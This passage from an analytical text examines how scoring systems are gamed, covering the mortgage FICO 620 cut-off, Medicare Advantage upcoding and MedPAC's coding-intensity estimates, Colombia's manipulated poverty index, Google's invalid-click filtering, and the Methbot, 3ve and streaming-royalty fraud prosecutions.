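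Rating agencies used models of this kind to value the securities. In November 2007 Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults for loans without documentation by about 60%. Retraining the models on recent loans would have helped sooner, but borrowers take time to default, so each retrained model would still have reflected how lenders behaved a year or two earlier.

### The jump at 620

Lenders also made noticeably more loans to people with FICO scores just above 620 than to people just below. The loans just above 620 defaulted more often, even though a borrower with a score of 621 should be very slightly safer than one with 619.

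In a 2010 paper, Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig attributed the jump to securitisation. They argued that firms buying loans were reluctant to take any with a score below 620, so lenders could sell loans above that score more easily and checked those borrowers less carefully. If this is right, the cut-off works as a natural experiment, because borrowers just above and just below it are nearly identical and only the ease of selling their loans differs.

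Bubb and Kaufman (2009), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, accept the jump but not the explanation. They argue that lenders would adopt such a cut-off even if they kept every loan, because investigating an applicant has a fixed cost. In their model an applicant repays with probability *x*, and for a cost *c* (as a share of the loan) the lender can investigate and detect a future defaulter with probability *s*. Investigating saves the lender (1 − *x*)*s* on average, so it pays only when

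*x* < 1 − *c*/*s*.

With *c* = 0.01 and *s* = 0.5, the lender investigates applicants up to a repayment probability of 98% and approves everyone above that without investigating. Just above the cut-off, 2% of loans default, compared with about 1% just below it, where the lender has already turned away half of the future defaulters. The default rate therefore doubles at the cut-off even though the lender sells no loans.

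The two accounts imply different patterns of loan sales. If the buyers' rule caused the jump, the share of loans that lenders sold should also have risen at 620. Bubb and Kaufman had data on nearly 60% of active US home mortgages. In their main sample, of loans that met the standards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, lending and defaults jumped at 620 but the share sold did not. Lenders that sold few of their loans used the cut-off at least as much as those that sold many. Widely used underwriting software could plausibly explain the lenders' cut-off, because it was more likely to refer an application for manual review if the score was below certain levels.

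In markets without Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, lenders sold a smaller share of loans with scores below 620. Bubb and Kaufman argue that smaller buyers were cautious because they knew lenders had inside information about the loans the lenders had investigated. Keys and colleagues would also predict that pattern, so the evidence from these markets is less decisive. The two sides also interpret the effects of state laws against predatory lending differently. Bubb and Kaufman make the stronger case for the large market where they found no jump in sales.

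Their result leaves most of Rajan and colleagues' finding intact, even though Seru and Vig co-wrote both papers that blame securitisation. A fixed cost of investigation can explain why lenders check less above a certain score, but it does not by itself explain why they relied more on scores every year or why an older model increasingly underestimated defaults.

The bunching at Colombia's welfare cut-off suggests that scores were altered, but the extra loans at a credit score of 620 can result from lenders' approval decisions without borrowers changing anything.

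### Why scores still rank borrowers

Throughout, people with lower scores still defaulted more often, apart from the small reversal at scores like 620. The failed default models mostly got the level of default wrong. Their errors were largest for borrowers with low scores, so the gap in default between low-score and high-score borrowers was wider than the models predicted.

One reason is that most of what goes into a score takes a long time to fake. A phone user in the Kenyan experiment could send fewer texts the same afternoon, but a borrower usually has to pay on time for five years to build a five-year record of punctual payments, which is what a lender wants anyway. Piggybacking was attractive because it offered a quick way to improve one of the features that normally take longest to build.

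Lenders can also check information that the score leaves out. Rajan and colleagues found that the old model's errors were smaller for loans with full documentation, which included evidence of the borrower's job, income and assets, than for loans with little documentation. But a lender that expects to sell the loan may not want to check.

Finally, repayment gives scorers a steady but incomplete record of actual outcomes. Lenders see repayment only from people they approved, and only after lending the money. The record also offers little protection against synthetic identities, in which a fraudster combines real and invented personal details, such as a genuine Social Security number and a false name. The fraudster may repay small debts for months to build up a good file, then borrow as much as possible and disappear. Until then the payments are real, so a score fitted to them has no basis for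 marking the file down. Stopping this kind of input tampering requires checking that the borrower exists, ideally against records the fraudster did not help create.

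## Government payment records: Medicare risk scores and Colombia's poverty index

When a government pays out money based on a score, no default can later reveal that the score was wrong, as it can with a loan, because nobody has to repay the money. In Medicare Advantage, the private branch of Medicare, insurers also report the diagnoses that determine their own payments. According to MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), the annual report of the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, the program had about 34.9 million members in 2025 and is projected to cost $615 billion in 2026. Its risk scores come from a linear regression. Colombia's poverty index was hardly learned from data at all, but its single cut-off makes gaming of the scores much easier to see.

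### What one diagnosis is worth

Officials fit the Medicare regression to patients in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. The regression uses age, sex, groups of diagnoses and other facts about a patient to predict what Medicare spends on that patient in a year. The patient's risk score is this prediction divided by average spending, so a score of 1.0 means predicted spending is average.

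Johnson's *Accuracy of Medicare Advantage risk adjustment at the plan level*, a September 2026 presentation to MedPAC, lists the official weights for one patient. The patient is a 74-year-old woman who lives outside an institution and does not receive Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes.

| Entry in her record | Risk score | Predicted spending |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and circumstances | 0.395 | $4,170 |
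| Diabetes, with chronic complications | 0.166 | $1,753 |
| Vascular disease, also with complications | 0.455 | $4,804 |
| Total | 1.016 | $10,727 |

With only diabetes on record, her score would be 0.561. The vascular diagnosis raises it by 81%. Suppose her insurer receives $10,558 a year for a member with a score of 1.0. That is the average spending figure on which these weights are based, though real rates vary with the county and the insurer's bid. The vascular diagnosis then adds $4,804 a year, or about $4,520 after a flat cut that Medicare makes to insurers' scores. The insurer receives this money regardless of how much it spends on her.

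Competition pressures insurers to record more diagnoses. Johnson compares two insurers with equally healthy members and the same bid. One has an average risk score of 1.035, and the other, which records more diagnoses, has an average of 1.085. Medicare pays the first a rebate of $88 per member per month and the second $120. Insurers use rebates to offer extras such as dental care or lower premiums, so the insurer that records fewer diagnoses may have to charge its members for the same extras or lose members to its rival.

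### Thorough, selective and false records

*Understanding and Addressing Upcoding* (Dowd, 2025) notes that "upcoding" has several meanings. Recording a disease the patient never had is fraud. But Medicare allows insurers to record additional diagnoses that a patient has, and it pays more for some combinations, such as diabetes with congestive heart failure.

Many insurer practices fall between these two cases. Some insurers send doctors a form listing diagnoses a patient may have, and pay them for completing it or for each diagnosis they submit. Some assess members' health at home, sometimes relying on what members say about their own conditions. Many run chart reviews, in which staff search old medical records for diagnoses that no doctor put on a claim. MedPAC counted 9 million diagnosis groups in 2022 that came only from chart reviews and 5.7 million only from health assessments. No other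 record showed a doctor or hospital treating those conditions that year. The two sources together brought insurers about $34 billion in 2023.

A chart review meant to correct the record should remove wrong diagnoses as well as add missing ones. Several lawsuits allege that insurers used these reviews only to add diagnoses. MedPAC also reports that some insurers and their contractors appear to use artificial intelligence to find inputs for the risk score model, by picking out the charts most likely to raise revenue.

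Even a true diagnosis can lead to overpayment. Traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors by procedure, which gives them little reason to list every disease. When they leave one out, the regression attributes the cost of treating it to other factors, such as age, and raises their weights. An insurer that records every disease is paid through those inflated weights and again through the diagnosis. The extra payments are therefore a fair measure of what the incentive costs Medicare, but they don't reliably indicate dishonesty.

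### Separating records from illness

Members of private plans might have higher scores because they are sicker. To rule this out, *Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) uses county-wide data. When people in a county move from traditional Medicare to private plans, the overall health of the county's older population stays the same. If the county's average score rises anyway, the increase must come from how diagnoses are recorded. For example, if another 10% of a county's patients switch and the average score rises by 0.6%, switching has raised those patients' scores by about 6% on average.

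Geruso and Layton estimate that people in private plans have risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have in traditional Medicare. The increase was largest among insurers most closely integrated with doctors, according to UT Austin's *upcoding inflates medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015). MedPAC summarises the county results as an increase of about 6% in a member's first year and another 2% in the second.

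MedPAC, which calls the same gap coding intensity, measures it by assuming that groups of people who match on age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and residence in an institution are about equally ill. In 2024, private-plan members whose scores depended on diagnoses had an average score of 1.186, compared with 1.028 for a matching mix of patients in traditional Medicare. Scores based on demographic facts alone were almost identical, at 1.004 and 1.005, so MedPAC attributes nearly the whole difference to how diagnoses are recorded. Including new members, whose scores don't yet use diagnoses, lowers its estimate of the gap from 15.4% to 14.7%. Adding patients with kidney failure, who have a separate formula, lowers it to about 14%.

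Insurers can reasonably object to the assumption, because if private plans attract people who are sicker than others of the same age and sex, MedPAC is counting real illness as coding. Insurers can also say that traditional Medicare's records are at fault, and MedPAC agrees that doctors there do not report every diagnosis. To test its assumption, MedPAC added race and the original reason for joining Medicare to the comparison. The estimates moved by less than one percentage point, and adding race made the gap slightly larger. The test doesn't rule out health differences that these factors miss.

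Evidence from outside the payment system is more persuasive. MedPAC cites a study by Oseran and colleagues that used laboratory results and medical records, and found that obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common in private plans than in traditional Medicare. But another study found that in the data insurers submit for payment, obesity was recorded 96% more often and moderate kidney disease 56% more often than in traditional Medicare. Diabetes really was more common in private plans, so at least some of the additional diagnoses are right.

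A second comparison covers patients whose doctors joined corporate practices, many of which share in the insurer's payment. The patients' risk scores rose by 25% within two years and 35% within five, but the patients used no more care, and scores calculated from their prescriptions did not rise. If they had been getting that much sicker, their use of medicines would probably have reflected it.

For 2026, MedPAC projects coding intensity of about 10%. Medicare's flat cut offsets part of that, and the rest accounts for $22 billion of the $76 billion by which payments to private plans will exceed what traditional Medicare would have spent on the same people. Most of the excess, $57 billion, arises because people who join private plans tend to cost less than their scores predict, even before an insurer has recorded anything about them, so perfectly accurate records would not remove it. (The two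 figures add up to slightly more than $76 billion because payments would otherwise be about $3 billion below traditional Medicare's costs.)

### The flat cut

Since 2010 the agency that runs Medicare, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), has reduced all insurers' risk scores by the same percentage. The cut began at 3.41% and reached 5.9% in 2018. The law sets 5.9% as the minimum, and CMS has never cut more than that.

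MedPAC calculates that a full correction for 2026 would require a 9.3% cut. But raising the cut from 5.9% to 9.3% would do little to reduce the incentive to add diagnoses. An insurer keeps about 94 cents of every dollar that an added diagnosis brings in at 5.9%, and would still keep about 91 cents at 9.3%.

The flat cut also takes the same share from every insurer. In 2024, coding intensity among the ten largest insurers ranged from about 8% below traditional Medicare to about 20% above it. Roughly half of all insurers, with 16% of members, had coding intensity below the size of the cut, so they lost more from it than they had gained by coding. In Björkegren and colleagues' model, a uniform correction like this works only if everyone finds gaming equally easy. MedPAC has suggested grouping insurers by how intensively they code and applying a larger cut to the heaviest coders.

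### New weights

In 2015, Geruso argued for a more selective remedy, telling UT Austin that payment formulas should give "less importance" to the conditions most open to manipulation. Frankel and Kartik's theory also supports this approach. CMS had already begun a similar change, phasing in a formula between 2014 and 2016 that left out some of the diagnoses insurers recorded unusually often. MedPAC estimates that this reduced coding intensity by about 2.5 percentage points.

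The improvement did not last. Coding intensity rose from 10.1% in 2016 to 17.4% in 2021, according to a study by Kronick and colleagues that MedPAC cites.

CMS phased in a larger revision, called V28, from 2024 to 2026. It removed angina, a kind of chest pain, from the risk score. The heaviest-coding fifth of contracts had recorded angina 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare. V28 also gave diabetes the same weight with or without complications. Private insurers had been reporting fewer uncomplicated cases than traditional Medicare and many more complicated ones, but coding a case as complicated no longer raises the payment for diabetes.

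MedPAC ran the old and new formulas on the same 2024 records. Coding intensity was about 18% under the old formula, V24, and 9% under the new one, V28. Because the records were identical, the drop comes entirely from the weights and doesn't show whether insurers changed their behaviour. Under V24, coding intensity had risen another 0.7 points since 2023, so insurers were still adding diagnoses, though more slowly than before.

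Insurers may yet learn which diagnoses raise payments under V28. A year earlier, MedPAC had projected coding intensity of 16% for 2025, partly because it expected them to adapt quickly. It has now lowered that projection to 12%. But the 2024 scores use diagnoses from 2023, before V28 affected any payments, so they are poor evidence of how well the new formula will work once insurers adapt to it. MedPAC acknowledges that its 2026 projection does not explicitly account for insurers' response.

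V28 also cut payments to some insurers that had not been coding heavily. The table shows how much coding intensity fell, on average, when MedPAC switched formulas.

| Insurer's coding intensity under V24 | Average change under V28 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| More than 10% below traditional Medicare | +0.3 |
| 0 to 10% below | −1.6 |
| 0 to 5% above | −7.9 |
| 5 to 10% above | −5.0 |
| 10 to 15% above | −5.5 |
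| 15 to 20% above | −8.5 |
| 20 to 25% above | −11.5 |
| More than 25% above | −23.3 |

The insurers that coded most heavily lost the most, as CMS intended. But insurers with coding only 0 to 5% above traditional Medicare, who had about 9% of membership, lost more than the two groups above them. An insurer that started 3% above traditional Medicare and lost 7.9 points would end up 4.9% below it. After the flat cut, its scores would be more than 10% too low by MedPAC's measure. Results also varied widely between similar insurers: three with coding intensity between 14.5% and 14.9% under V24 had 0.5%, 8.6% and 11.8% under V28. Even so, MedPAC considers the change well targeted overall, and the rebates that pay for members' extra benefits reached a record in 2026.

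Johnson's presentation includes the option of refitting the regression to private insurers' own records, which already reflect gaming. This could bring the weights closer to what the diagnoses cost in private plans, but an insurer that recorded more diagnoses than its rivals would still gain. Johnson also lists machine learning as a way to predict costs more accurately, though the formula may be harder to interpret. A more accurate formula based on the same diagnoses would still reward insurers for recording more of them. Excluding diagnoses that appear only in health assessments or chart reviews reduces that incentive more directly. MedPAC recommended the exclusion for health assessments in 2016.

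### Record audits and lawsuits

Medicare requires the patient's medical record to support every diagnosis. CMS audits a sample of records after it has paid, and insurers must return money for unsupported diagnoses. The audits for 2007 found that CMS had overpaid insurers by well over 10% on most of the contracts checked. CMS recovered just $13.7 million from 37 contracts, because it collected only for the 7,437 members in its samples. It did no audits for 2008, 2009 or 2010.

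Such small recoveries are a weak deterrent. Under the rules that applied through 2017, CMS audited about 5% of contracts a year and sampled 201 members from each. In a contract with 50,000 members, the average member's chance of being sampled was about one in 5,000. The most common diagnosis groups are worth about $3,400 a year each, so an insurer that submitted a false diagnosis in one of them could expect to repay about 68 cents. Unless the insurer also fears a fraud case, that is thousands of times too small to meet Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's condition for deterrence.

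In 2023 CMS adopted a rule that let it apply the error rate in a sample to a much larger group of members. If it did this for all members of every contract, an insurer would expect to repay roughly the whole $3,400. That would remove the profit from a false diagnosis without adding a penalty. But for 2019 payments, CMS decided to audit only a tenth of the members in each contract, choosing those whose scores its model predicts would fall most in an audit.

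The insurer Humana sued over the rule, and in September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck it down because CMS had changed its justification without properly explaining why. CMS has appealed. The underlying dispute is whether insurers should get an allowance for errors in traditional Medicare's records. Insurers have a point, because officials fit the weights to claims that never had to meet the audit's standard of evidence. If some patients listed as diabetic in those claims were healthy, the weight for diabetes is too low, and an insurer that reports only documented cases will be underpaid for them.

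CMS tried again on 16 November 2026, when it proposed new changes to the audits. It estimates that the changes would recover an average of about $9 billion for each payment year, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

Audits can't close the whole gap, because a true diagnosis that a doctor in traditional Medicare would not have recorded passes an audit and still raises the payment. MedPAC says it is unknown how much coding intensity overlaps with the overpayments that audits look for.

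Fraud cases address the clearest abuses, one company at a time. *Monogram Health to pay $2.4M to settle Medicare Advantage upcoding allegations* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department accused Monogram, a home health company, of inflating diagnoses through contracts with Cigna and Humana. The $2.4 million settlement is tiny next to $22 billion a year, but one settlement doesn't show how much fraud cases recover in total. The case does show that contractors, as well as insurers, can profit from a higher score.

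### A poverty index with a cut-off at 47

Medicare pays for every additional point, so gaming spreads across the whole range of scores and researchers have to infer its size from averages. A cut-off concentrates gaming around a single score. In the 1990s Colombia began scoring poor families from 0 (poorest) to 100, based on an interview about their housing, utilities, education, work and household members. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised public health insurance.

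The score was a weighted average of the answers. Statisticians chose the weights with a form of principal component analysis, which finds the combination of answers that best captures the differences between households. They were not predicting a later outcome, so there was no true value to check a family's score against. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the software, and each municipality did the interviews and processed the answers.

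Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people in towns and cities from 1994 to 2003. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. Until then, the number of families at each score had changed smoothly around the cut-off of 47. From 1998, there were many more families just below the cut-off than just above it. As a share of each year's families, the drop at the cut-off was 0.02 percentage points in 1997, which is indistinguishable from zero, then 0.87 points in 1998, and it peaked at 1.68 points in 2001. For comparison, even the most common scores usually accounted for only a few percent of families each.

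The gaming appeared within about a year and a half of the formula's release and kept growing for another three years. Local politicians had already been using the programme more crudely to win votes. Many people at first thought that an interview was enough to qualify, and municipalities held unusually many interviews before the mayoral elections of 1994 to 1997. The extra interviews stopped being the best way to win votes once voters realised that they needed a low score and officials knew how to produce one.

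Most of the cheating was input tampering. Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers and found the same jump at 47, so in most places somebody had falsified the answers and the software had calculated the scores from them. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with the same schooling, earnings and possessions and a score of 31. Across the country, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers to others interviewed in the same place and month, and 97% of them scored below 47.

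About three million people had altered scores, by a rough calculation, equal to about a third of the number who should have qualified. Camacho and Conover found more bunching before elections in municipalities where the previous mayoral race had been close. A race closer by one standard deviation was associated with a gap around the cut-off about a sixth larger than average, though this estimate is fairly imprecise because it uses only 132 observations. The link did not appear in interviews held earlier in election years or in the year before, which supports the idea that politicians were buying votes. Mayors could not serve two terms in a row, but they could still help their party or run for another office later.

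### What bunching can and cannot reveal

Bunching is a useful test because it doesn't require knowing anyone's true score. Without gaming, there is usually no reason for many more families to score 46 than 48. Camacho and Conover checked several other possible causes. They counted the combinations of answers that produce each score and found no jump at 47. They also applied the formula to national household surveys, in which nobody had anything to gain from a low score, and the distribution was smooth in 1993, 1997 and 2003. A recession in 1999 made many Colombians poorer, but it could not have made scores bunch just below an administrative cutoff.

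The test can miss gaming further from the cut-off. The 45,000 people with a score of 31 add nothing to the jump at 47, and Camacho and Conover found them only by looking for repeated answers. Bunching also doesn't show who cheated, since a jump in a poverty index might come from families, interviewers or mayors.

Records from the country of Georgia help with that last problem because they contain the same families' scores before and after they had reason to cheat. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024), in *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation*, studied a cash benefit that drops sharply at a score of 65,000. The distribution of initial scores was smooth at that line, but final scores bunched just below it. Families could request a reassessment after their initial score, and about 10% of those just below the line did so, compared with about 30% of those just above it. The rate of reassessments started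 by the agency showed no such jump.

Families that asked for a new assessment were much less likely to report livestock the next time, while their reported land and housing, which are harder to hide from an inspector, hardly changed. Some families may have sold their animals, and others may have asked for a new assessment because the original score was unfair, so the bunching probably includes some honest appeals. The families most likely to game the score were rural and slightly poorer than others near the cutoff, so some of the money went to people in need even though they did not qualify under the formula.

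### A secret formula and 34 databases

Colombia replaced its index in 2003. The new version had a different questionnaire and a secret formula, and the government restricted interviews before elections in certain municipalities. Because the formula was secret, officials no longer knew how to aim for 47, but families could still hide what they owned. Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study by Bottia and colleagues that found manipulation by individuals under the new version too.

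Colombia's government began designing a fourth version of its poverty index in 2016, partly because the share of people with low scores had been rising under the third version while measured poverty fell. According to *Experimenting with poverty* (Lopez, 2020), the new formula also predicts how much income a person can generate, and the planning department plans to check people's answers against at least 34 public and private databases. The department refused to disclose the formula, arguing that people could use it to falsify their information.

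Cross-checking addresses input tampering better than secrecy does, because a family cannot easily change its tax or pension records to match what it tells an interviewer. It works less well in Colombia, where Lopez notes that 47% of workers have informal jobs, because much of their income will not appear in any database. An early comparison with health and pension records flagged 653,000 cases in which people appeared to have high incomes or to be dead. Some of these discrepancies may come from old or mistaken records, and neither the comparison nor the new formula comes with a before-and-after measure of gaming. Under the fourth version, inconsistent answers can also lead to legal or administrative action. Some people have refused interviews because they fear their scores will change, and under the new rules anyone who refuses to give the information loses access to the system.

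## Company disclosures and court records: invalid ad clicks

Nobody records why a person clicked on an ad, so an advertising network has to guess, whereas Colombia's planners can check a family's answers against other records. The network's guess directly determines whether the advertiser pays. Most of the filters began as hand-written rules, and learned models now do part of the filtering. The evidence on how well the filters work comes mainly from the companies that run them and from prosecutors, who see only the schemes that somebody caught.

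### Who gains from a false click

Google's advertising programme charged for showing ads until February 2002, when it added the option of paying per click. The advertiser sets a daily budget and the most it will pay for one click. Tuzhilin gives the example of an accounting firm that bids up to $10 a click on searches for "tax return" and spends no more than $100 a day. At $10 a click, a rival could use up that budget with ten clicks, and the firm's ad would disappear for roughly the rest of the day. The rival's own ad could then move up the page and, with one fewer bidder, might cost less per click.

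In March 2003 Google began placing ads on other people's websites and sharing the revenue with the owners (publishers). A publisher who is paid per click gains from every undetected false click. Tuzhilin considered this a more serious problem for Google than advertisers making false clicks on rivals' ads, particularly among small self-service publishers such as bloggers. A much larger share of clicks was invalid on publishers' sites, but it was unclear which group produced more invalid clicks in total.

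Google also keeps part of the money from every false click it misses, so it has a reason to set its cut-offs leniently. Tuzhilin found that engineers set them without input from the finance department or business units, except on the rule for double clicks and when a business unit asked for a second look at a blocked internet address that an important customer used. Tuzhilin also argued that leniency would be bad business, because the revenue at stake was small compared with what Google would lose if advertisers stopped trusting it. That risk gives Google a good reason to stop fraud that advertisers can see, but less reason to look for the rest.

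### The layers of defence in 2006

Tuzhilin wrote the report for the settlement of *Lane's Gifts v. Google*, a class action by advertisers, and had to judge whether Google's efforts against invalid clicks were reasonable. He visited Google's campus three times, interviewed more than a dozen staff, and reviewed internal documents that outsiders rarely see. Google supplied nearly all of this evidence.

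The system first discarded test clicks by Google's own employees and records too garbled to read. A series of filters then checked every remaining click within a short time. These filters had to be simple because clicks arrive constantly and a slow filter would fall behind.

After the filters, slower automated checks raised alerts about unusual patterns, using more data and longer periods than the filters could. Google could make the alerts more sensitive than the filters, because a false alert only wasted an investigator's time, while a filtering mistake cancelled a legitimate charge. In one attack, partly coordinated clicks from many internet addresses got past the filters, but an alert caught them. Another automated system monitored publishers and could warn them, close their accounts or refer them to a person.

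Human investigators handled the remaining suspicious cases and all complaints from advertisers. If they couldn't decide whether an advertiser's clicks were valid, Google refunded the advertiser. When Google expelled a publisher, it refunded advertisers for every ad click on the publisher's site over a certain period, including the valid ones. The filters accounted for most of the revenue Google gave up, and refunds after complaints were tiny by comparison.

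### How the filters changed

When Google started charging per click, it had three filters for invalid clicks, and it added no others until the summer of 2003. Tuzhilin could not see why it had waited, since some of the later filters were quite basic, and nobody who had worked on the problem in 2002 was available to explain. Google formed a dedicated team in the spring and summer of 2003, soon after it started paying publishers. The team added two filters that summer and another in January 2004.

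These still missed some of the more sophisticated attacks of 2004 and early 2005. Google added more filters around the winter and spring of 2005, began closing publishers' accounts automatically that summer, and introduced the first alerts in the last quarter of the year. Much of the defence therefore arrived between one and four years after the incentive to fake clicks. The history shows how fast Google reacted, but it relies heavily on staff recollections and does not date the first false clicks, so we cannot tell from it how soon the gaming began.

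By 2006 new filters were adding little. The earlier filters had already caught all but 2% to 3% of the invalid clicks that one recent filter could identify. Tuzhilin took this as a sign that the system worked reasonably well, and hypothesized that most invalid clicks came from a few simple kinds of abuse. That may be right, but the same overlap would appear if the new filter looked for the same kinds of fraud as the old ones and they all missed the rest.

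### Why nobody can count every invalid click

To calculate a filter's error rate, Google would need to know which clicks were really invalid. Tuzhilin argues that it can't fully know this, because the usual definitions depend on what the person clicking intended. Even for double clicks, Google has to decide how soon a second click must follow the first to count as invalid, and it can't use any fact about the visitor's mind to choose between a limit of half a second and one second.

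In practice, Google therefore defines an invalid click as one its procedures reject. Because it keeps those procedures secret, advertisers can't read the definition that determines what they pay. Tuzhilin calls this the fundamental problem of paying per click and says advertisers can partly remedy it by trusting the search engine or hiring independent auditors.

Some clicks are impossible to classify, but that doesn't rule out a useful estimate of the error rates. Tuzhilin thought Google could make one by labeling samples of clicks, while Google's engineers considered an unbiased sample too hard to obtain. They did have investigators examine randomly chosen publishers, and the results were comparable to those of their ordinary work. Random selection is the right way to start, but if the investigators used their ordinary tools, they would have missed a well-disguised robot in the random sample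 too.

Tuzhilin concluded that Google's efforts were reasonable, but also that its evidence would not satisfy a scientist.

### What the 0.02% figure measured

In 2007 Google reported that it had marked fewer than 10% of all clicks as invalid in every quarter since 2002, mostly before billing. It also reported that fewer than 0.02% of clicks had passed its own checks but were found invalid when it investigated advertisers' complaints. Google called the second figure the measure of "impact" on advertisers. Each percentage point of clicks was worth more than $100 million a year, so 0.02% would be worth roughly $2 million.

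The second figure includes only the missed clicks that somebody noticed. Suppose complaints lead Google to refund 150 clicks per million, a rate *d* of 0.015%. If advertisers report and Google confirms a share *q* of all missed invalid clicks, the total rate of missed invalid clicks is *d*/*q*.

| Share of missed clicks reported and confirmed (*q*) | Missed clicks per million | Share of all clicks |
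|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 0.03% |
| 10% | 1,500 | 0.15% |
| 1% | 15,000 | 1.5% |
| 0.2% | 75,000 | 7.5% |

All four rows are consistent with Google's figure. Google did not publish *q*, but there are reasons to expect it to be low. Advertisers see only the traffic on their own sites, and Google won't tell them which clicks it billed as valid. The filters also remove the crudest fraud first, so the clicks they miss are likely to be the hardest for advertisers to recognise.

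The table shows why a low detected rate doesn't imply a low undetected rate. Search Engine Land's article about the announcement, *Google*, accepted that the undetected rate was impossible to know, but guessed that it was probably low if the detected rate was. Google told the site that the detected rate had been falling because its systems were improving, but better-disguised robots would have produced the same trend.

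The 10% figure is no better as a measure of the invalid clicks that filters miss. Google pointed out that an attacker could send $1 million worth of clicks to an advertiser with a daily budget of $10. If the filters caught them, the invalid rate would jump, but the advertiser would lose nothing.

Estimates from outside Google had a different flaw. Click Forensics, a detection company that had once employed Tuzhilin as a consultant, estimated the industry's click fraud rate at 14.2% for one quarter. Google replied that such estimates included clicks it had never charged for, and Search Engine Land found the reply convincing. This is a good objection to the 14.2% estimate, but it doesn't show that the true rate was close to 0.02%.

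### Methbot and 3ve

Court files describe some of the undetected fraud. In 2018 US prosecutors charged eight men over two schemes, Methbot and 3ve, that sold advertising space on fake web pages viewed by fake visitors. The cases show how long a large scheme can last, but they are poor evidence about Google's click filters, because both schemes sold mostly ad views, including video ads, and had to get past the filters of specialist detection firms.

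Methbot ran from about September 2014 to December 2016, according to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018). Its operators rented more than 1,900 servers and tampered with the inputs by making the servers look like people browsing at home. By late October 2014, they were already exchanging code and advice on making the bots more lifelike. Advertisers paid more than $7 million. On one day in October 2016, the operators recorded over $56,000 from 16 million false views, or about a third of a cent each. At that daily rate, the scheme would have reached $7 million in about four months, so it probably earned much less per day for most of its 27 months.

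Aleksandr Zhukov, the leader of the Methbot scheme, wrote in August 2015 that he planned to study the detection firms' filters. In October 2016 he found that one firm did not register his traffic as fraudulent, and on 10 December he offered a possible partner traffic that he said would pass several firms' filters. Ten days later researchers at a New York cybersecurity company, also part of the detection industry, exposed the scheme in a public report. The advertisers' complaints had not brought it down, which suggests that they recognised only a very small share of the false views.

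The charges cover 3ve from its start in December 2015 until October 2018. It used computers that criminals had infected without the owners' knowledge, more than 1.7 million at one point. From January 2016 to May 2017 it brought in over $29 million. Its operators checked whether detection firms had already flagged a computer, and avoided using flagged ones with buyers who relied on those firms. The firms' verdicts protected buyers but also helped the operators choose which computers to use. Over about four months, the operators checked more than 9.7 million internet addresses.

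Computerworld's *Charges laid over 3ve, Methbot ad fraud schemes* reports that the security firm White Ops worked with Google for more than a year to analyse and expose 3ve. MarTech's *Feds take down international hacker ring that cost advertisers millions* reports that the FBI then coordinated the removal of 3ve's infrastructure in a way that Google said would make it hard to rebuild.

The 3ve scheme was a year old when Methbot was exposed and collapsed, and it continued for nearly two more years. Its leader, Sergey Ovsyannikov, had also advised Methbot's operators and bought traffic from them.

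The US Department of Justice announced that a jury convicted Zhukov in May 2021, and that the court sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $3.8 million. Ovsyannikov and a colleague pleaded guilty, according to the department's *Two Kazakh Cybercriminals Plead Guilty in Global Digital Advertising Fraud*. The department later recovered more than $15 million from Swiss accounts in the 3ve case, about half of what the scheme took in during the 17 months for which prosecutors gave a total.

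### Fake listeners and real royalties

Music streaming has the same problem, except that the money comes from other musicians. A platform typically puts a percentage of its revenue into a royalty pool and divides the pool according to each song's share of streams. Suppose the pool is $1 million and there are 200 million genuine streams, each worth half a cent. Someone who adds 2 million fake streams collects about $9,900, and everyone else together receives that much less. The platform pays out $1 million either way, so it has less direct reason than an advertiser to care who gets the money.

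From 2017 to 2024, Michael Smith, a musician in North Carolina, used automated accounts to play songs he owned and collect royalties, according to the US Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* (2024). In October 2017 he calculated that 1,040 accounts, each playing about 636 songs a day, would earn $3,307 a day, or $1.2 million a year. By June 2019 he reported earning about $110,000 a month. The accounts needed paid subscriptions, and he spent more than $1.3 million of the royalties on them between about 2020 and 2023.

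The platforms' checks looked for songs with suspiciously many plays, so Smith spread the plays over more songs. He couldn't write enough himself, so from 2018 an AI music company supplied him with thousands of songs a week, and eventually hundreds of thousands in total. The songs did not have to be good, because the royalty formula counts plays and doesn't measure quality.

Companies suspected Smith early. A distributor told him in March 2018 that one of his songs showed signs of streaming abuse, and that October it planned to remove all his releases. In March 2019 a streaming platform concluded that he had committed fraud and told another distributor. Smith denied everything and carried on. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which pays royalties to songwriters, suspended his payments in spring 2023, according to The Washington Times (2024), five years after the first warning. The weak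 point was how companies acted on their suspicions, because dropping a customer does little good if the customer can go to another distributor.

Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and on 6 October the court sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) reports that prosecutors had asked for nearly four years. Smith also agreed to return $8 million, less than the $10 million in the indictment. His lawyers argued that the scheme had not really affected any artists. Under the pool formula, it must have reduced other musicians' payments, although each musician's loss would usually have been too small to notice.

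### Invalid clicks in 2025 and 2026

Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ad Network Invalid Clicks Report* (2026) summarises the analyst Mike Ryan's study of more than 550 million clicks on e-commerce ads from the last quarter of 2025. On Google's display network, which places ads on other companies' sites and apps, nearly one click in five was invalid, but Ryan assumed that most of these were accidents. Over 10% of clicks on the sites of Google's search partners were invalid, and a clear majority of those invalid clicks looked deliberate. On YouTube, Gmail, Maps and Discover, the rate of deliberate invalid clicks was close to zero, which Ryan thought seemed too good to be true.

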